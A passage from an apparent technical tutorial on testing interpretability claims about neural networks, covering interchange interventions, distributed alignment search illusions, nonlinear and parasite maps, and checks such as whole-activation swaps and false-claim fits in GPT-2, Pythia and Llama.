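δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²).

These add up to δ. After 1,000 swaps the margin is now 9.5 points, more than twice as wide.

A method based on betting narrows it again. For each possible value m of the true average, the researcher starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and multiplies it after each test by

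1 + λ(Y − m),

where Y is the test's score and λ is a bet chosen from earlier results. If m is correct, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the researcher rejects any m for which it does. Suppose m is 0.9, λ is 0.5 and every swap succeeds. The capital grows by a factor of 1.05 each time and passes 20 after 62 swaps.

Asiaee applied both methods to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 that help it identify which of two people receives something in a sentence. Copying the heads' activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one restored about 97% of the normal behavior. It took 102 tests to certify that at least 90% was restored using the betting method, compared with 1,875 using the simpler method.

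A certificate applies only to the kind of intervention the researcher specified. Asiaee also simplified a small digit-recognition network by keeping half of the units in one layer, then swapped units between images in both versions. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two versions agreed 99% of the time, and betting certified at least 90% agreement after 64 tests. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. More tests would make either figure more precise but wouldn't show which kind of swap is the right test of the explanation.

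## How a wrong map can pass the intervention test

An interchange intervention can give the predicted output on every pair of inputs even when the map misdescribes the network. The risk is greatest when training chooses what to swap, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), because training rewards any direction that produces the predicted output, whether or not the network normally uses it.

### A direction that borrows its effect

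In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a network that copies its input to explain one way a wrong map can pass the intervention test. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could change the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third carries the input to the output.

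If the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 3) and the correct output, 3. Another option is to swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected first number with the dormant second number. The source is √2 further along v than the base, so the swap adds (1, 1, 0) and gives (2, 1, 1). The output is again 3, although the third number never changed. The swap used the difference in the disconnected number to activate the dormant one, which changed the output.

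Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off as John hands something over, the model names Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name position to avoid, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The researchers used DAS to find one direction among that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then swapped the values along each direction between sentences that introduce the names in opposite orders. In the table, 100% means the swap removed the model's preference for the right name, and a higher value means the model on average preferred the wrong one.

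| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: entire activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
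| Residual stream: entire activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

An MLP can have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on including some of these dimensions, whereas swapping the entire activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. In the residual stream, at least one later component reads every direction, so the researchers instead removed the part of the direction learned there that the three main name-copying heads don't read, which made little difference.

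Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. Makelov and colleagues found that intervening along certain directions in single MLPs made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole MLP activation. They also studied ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP, because other researchers had found that it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They could approximate ROME's edits by intervening along one direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated almost all of the effect, so a successful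 edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

### The reply, and what remains disputed

According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using directions with no effect isn't inherently a fault. They argued that a network's representation of a variable can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. If so, a real representation can also have a disconnected part, and a weaker effect after removing that part doesn't by itself discredit the map.

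The copying network supports this reply. We can describe its hidden layer with three other perpendicular directions: (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 2)/√6 and (1, −1, −1)/√3. The second is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output, and the third is dormant, because every activation is zero along it. In these coordinates, the supposedly illusory first direction carries the input, and the original third number is a mixture of the other two directions. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, but argue that it isn't in GPT-2, where a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

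The GPT-2 result could also mean that the MLP represents the order of the names twice, with effects that cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair of canceling representations. The dispute is therefore partly about what should count as a representation. A researcher doesn't have to settle it to find that the MLP as a whole passes on almost none of the signal.

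### When a part does more than the whole

Swapping the whole activation also helps check the size of an effect. In the copying network, a swap along (1, 1, 1)/√3 turns the activation (1, 0, 1) into (7/3, 4/3, 7/3), which gives an output of 5. Swapping the whole activation would give 3, the source's own output.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. The whole swap here raises the output by 2 and the chosen direction raises it by 4, so everything else must lower it by about 2. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output back, so the larger effect is not evidence that the part isolates a concept more cleanly.

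DAS often finds such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammar tasks, its median score is two to three times that of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS on 14 models to match the effect of replacing the entire input instead of exceeding it. This removed most of the excess at the last activation before the output. At earlier layers, ordinary DAS also produced effects where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect.

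The successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream probably has some of this excess, since it removed 140.7% of the preference while the whole activation removed 123.6%. A direction that Makelov and colleagues calculated from the name-copying heads' attention, without DAS, removed 111.5%. The excess makes the size of the learned direction's effect a poor measure of what the network does, but it doesn't make the direction wrong. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the problem, because once an answer has changed, pushing it further doesn't change the score.

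The whole-activation swap requires no training, but it can miss a variable. If two words in a sentence both carry the information, swapping the activation at one leaves the other in place, and the output may move only halfway.

### Several algorithms and several places

Méloux and colleagues showed that a network can match several algorithms and one algorithm can match several parts of a network. A small network that adds three numbers illustrates the first ambiguity. Suppose its hidden layer stores x, y and z in separate neurons, and its output is their sum. The base input is [1, 3, 5] and the source input is [4, 5, 6].

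| Algorithm | Direction swapped | New activation | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds x and y first | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3.5, 5.5, 5) | 14 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Adds y and z first | (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (1, 4.5, 6.5) | 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Adds x and z first | (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (3, 3, 7) | 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

The network adds the three numbers in one step, but all three algorithms would also pass on every other pair of inputs, so more swaps of the same kind can't tell them apart. Swapping one neuron at a time would distinguish them, because it shows that the layer still holds x, y and z individually. Geiger and colleagues did something similar with BERT when they split a subspace for the relation between two words into parts for the words themselves.

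The copying network is an example of the second kind. Swapping along a direction (a, b, c) of length one gives the right output whenever (a + c)(2b + c) = 1, and infinitely many directions satisfy this equation. A researcher who runs DAS once and gets a perfect score has found one of them. Running DAS again from different random starting points may reveal others.

The remedy is to search deliberately for rival maps, running a new fit for each alternative algorithm or location. This search has no natural end, so a paper should list the rivals it tested, as Wu and colleagues did with their four algorithms for Alpaca.

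### A map flexible enough to match anything

More rival maps can pass the test when maps are allowed to be nonlinear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm that solves the same task.

Their proof makes five assumptions:

1. All possible inputs would fit in a numbered list, as texts do.
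2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The map first recodes each activation so that every coordinate identifies the entire input. In the adding network, it might turn the activation for [1, 3, 5] into (0.135, 0.135) and the one for [4, 5, 6] into (0.456, 0.456). Suppose the first coordinate is meant to hold x + y. Replacing the first input's first coordinate with the second's gives (0.456, 0.135), a pair that no input produces. The map has to convert this pair back into an ordinary activation before the network can continue, and nothing restricts which activation that is. Because the pair identifies both inputs, it determines the algorithm's answer, 4 + 5 + 5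 = 14. The map can therefore convert the pair into any unused activation that makes the network output 14.

The proof repeats this step for every possible swap, one layer at a time. Unused activations always remain, because no numbered list can include every point in a continuous space. The finished map is a lookup table that carries out the algorithm itself, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network reaches its answers.

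A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find it. To test this, the researchers used reversible neural networks to map Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was again to name the person who receives something. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned it, but the nonlinear maps could match the algorithm to every model. On versions with random weights, the maps were 100% accurate at every size. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

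The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began, whereas a linear map's score tracked the model's performance much more closely. But in a small network that compares pairs of objects, an algorithm that only remembers the first object scored about 50% even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

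Running the same procedure on an untrained network revealed the problem, and so did testing on unfamiliar names, where the maps' accuracy was low. The untrained network would also be a useful control for the nonlinear maps in Arad and colleagues' competition. Allowing only linear maps would have prevented the problem, but it would also miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks, which they call the nonlinear representation dilemma.

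### How a subject's gender can seem to choose the verb

Linear maps can be wrong too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues start with an implausible algorithm that makes the verb singular if the subject of the sentence is a man and plural if it is a woman. The algorithm would produce "The woman next to the counter are".

In one thought experiment, a language model that handles English verbs correctly is given one extra neuron. The neuron's value is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but nothing else in the model uses it, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

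Let the first coordinate of an activation be the new neuron and the second be the verb direction, where negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". A sentence about one man might be at (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about one woman at (1, −0.5), a difference of (2, 0). Suppose we swap their components along (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the two axes. This adds (1, 1) to the man's activation, which moves it to (0, 0.5) and changes the verb to "are". It moves the woman's activation to (0, −1.5), so her verb stays "is". Both results match the absurd algorithm, even though gender has no influence on the verb in this model.

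The researchers call the combination a parasite feature. Unlike the illusion in GPT-2, it doesn't require either direction to be idle. The model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the verb direction all the time. The altered activation can therefore be one the model often produces for other sentences, so a check for unnatural activations may not detect it.

Their theorem gives three conditions under which some reversible linear map will find a parasite feature:

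1. A steering direction exists. Pushing an activation past a threshold t on one side gives one output, and pushing it past −t gives the other.
2. A discriminating direction exists. One class of inputs is always above d on it and the other is always below −d.
3. The two directions aren't parallel, and the classes are far enough apart compared with the variation within each class.

For the third condition, let m be the furthest that any activation lies along the steering direction, g the smallest distance from an activation to a threshold, and r the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the discriminating direction. The requirement is

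g ÷ r > (m + t) ÷ 2d.

The map can convert differences along one direction into movements along the other at a rate k that meets two conditions. A swap between classes must push the activation past the threshold from any starting point, so 2dk must be greater than m + t. A swap within a class must not cross a threshold, so rk must be less than g. With d = 1, r = 0.2, m = 3, t = 1 and g = 0.5, any k between 2 and 2.5 meets both conditions.

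A rotation can't amplify differences in this way, so it needs stricter conditions, including d > m + t. The example doesn't meet that condition, because d is 1 and m + t is 4, but other cases can.

The theorem also assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answers. It shows that a swap between two inputs of the same class leaves the output unchanged, which is the correct result only if the output was correct before the swap. The gender example violates this assumption, because swapping between two sentences about women leaves the verb as "is" while the algorithm requires "are". Comparing the unaltered model with the algorithm would immediately rule out this map. Parasites are more dangerous when attached to algorithms that fit the model's ordinary behavior.

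Sutter and colleagues then looked for the gender feature in actual language models. They used a map that rotates the activation and then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia 1B, swapping one of those coordinates strongly affected the verb across many layers, and the effect was weaker with an ordinary rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did just as well, and at the best layer each map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by roughly 12.

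### Carrying the one

The second case is the method people use to add by hand, which a researcher could easily believe a model uses too. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. *MIB* includes this carry as a plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. The benchmark's methods found only weak evidence of it. If the variable exists, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

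Sutter and colleagues could make such swaps work with the slightly more flexible map, and the swaps worked best at layer 20. From intervention accuracy alone, someone could reasonably have concluded that the network represented the carry in a form that rotations had missed and the new map had found. Three further tests gave evidence against that conclusion.

In the first, the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace and asked the model to add. Its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before the removal and an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. The model barely needs the subspace to find the answer, even though changing the subspace is enough to change the answer. This isn't conclusive, because another part of the model might have compensated for the removal.

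For the second test, the researchers plotted how the output changed across the subspace. For each point, they moved a random prompt's activation there and recorded how much the answer changed. They made a similar plot for a genuine feature in Pythia, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Singular and plural sentences were each inside the region that produces the matching verb. In the plot for addition, sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups, but both were in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by ten were on either side, along the other diagonal.

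Suppose, in round numbers, that sums without a carry are at (−1, 1) and sums with a carry are at (1, −1), and that the answer rises by ten when the two coordinates add up to more than 1. Copying only the first coordinate from a sum with a carry into a sum without one gives (1, 1), so the answer rises by ten. Copying both coordinates gives (1, −1), so the answer stays the same. If the subspace held the carry, copying both coordinates should work at least as well as copying one.

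For the third test, the researchers fitted the same kind of map to claims they knew were false. In these versions, the carry was supposed to change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. No method of addition works like that, but every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. So the success of the version with 10 is not evidence that the model carries.

This interpretation also fits an earlier result from Feucht and colleagues, who traced the same model's addition to layer 18. By layer 20, a carry would come too late to contribute to the sum, but a direction that raises the finished answer by ten would still work. Llama could still have a carry variable at another layer or in a nonlinear form.

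### What the checks cost

Testing on new data exposed the nonlinear maps, but it doesn't reliably expose parasites. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic (entertainment or food) control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives the map had never seen, swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37. The two directions that make up a parasite can each generalize well, and when they do, their combination does too.

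| Check | Wrong map it exposed | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | Name order in GPT-2's MLP | Misses information spread over several positions | No training |
| Allow only rotations | Carrying the one in Llama | Rotations can find illusions and parasites too | Variables stored in another form stay hidden |
| Test on new words | Nonlinear maps in Pythia | Parasites can pass | A second set of examples |
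| Remove the subspace | Carrying the one in Llama | Another component may compensate | No new fit |
| Fit a false claim | Carrying the one in Llama | The false claim must be about as hard to fit as the real one | One fit per claim |
| Search for rival maps | Partial sums in the adding network | Can't cover rivals that nobody proposes | One fit per rival |

The time needed to fit a map depends mostly on the size of the model and the number of examples. On one A40 graphics processor, fitting a map at a single layer took two minutes for the gender task in Pythia 1B and 95 minutes for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, searching all 32 of Llama's layers takes about 51 hours, and testing nine false claims at the best layer adds about 14. Researchers can save some of that time by first swapping the whole activation and removing the subspace, since a map that fails these tests may not be worth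 further fits.
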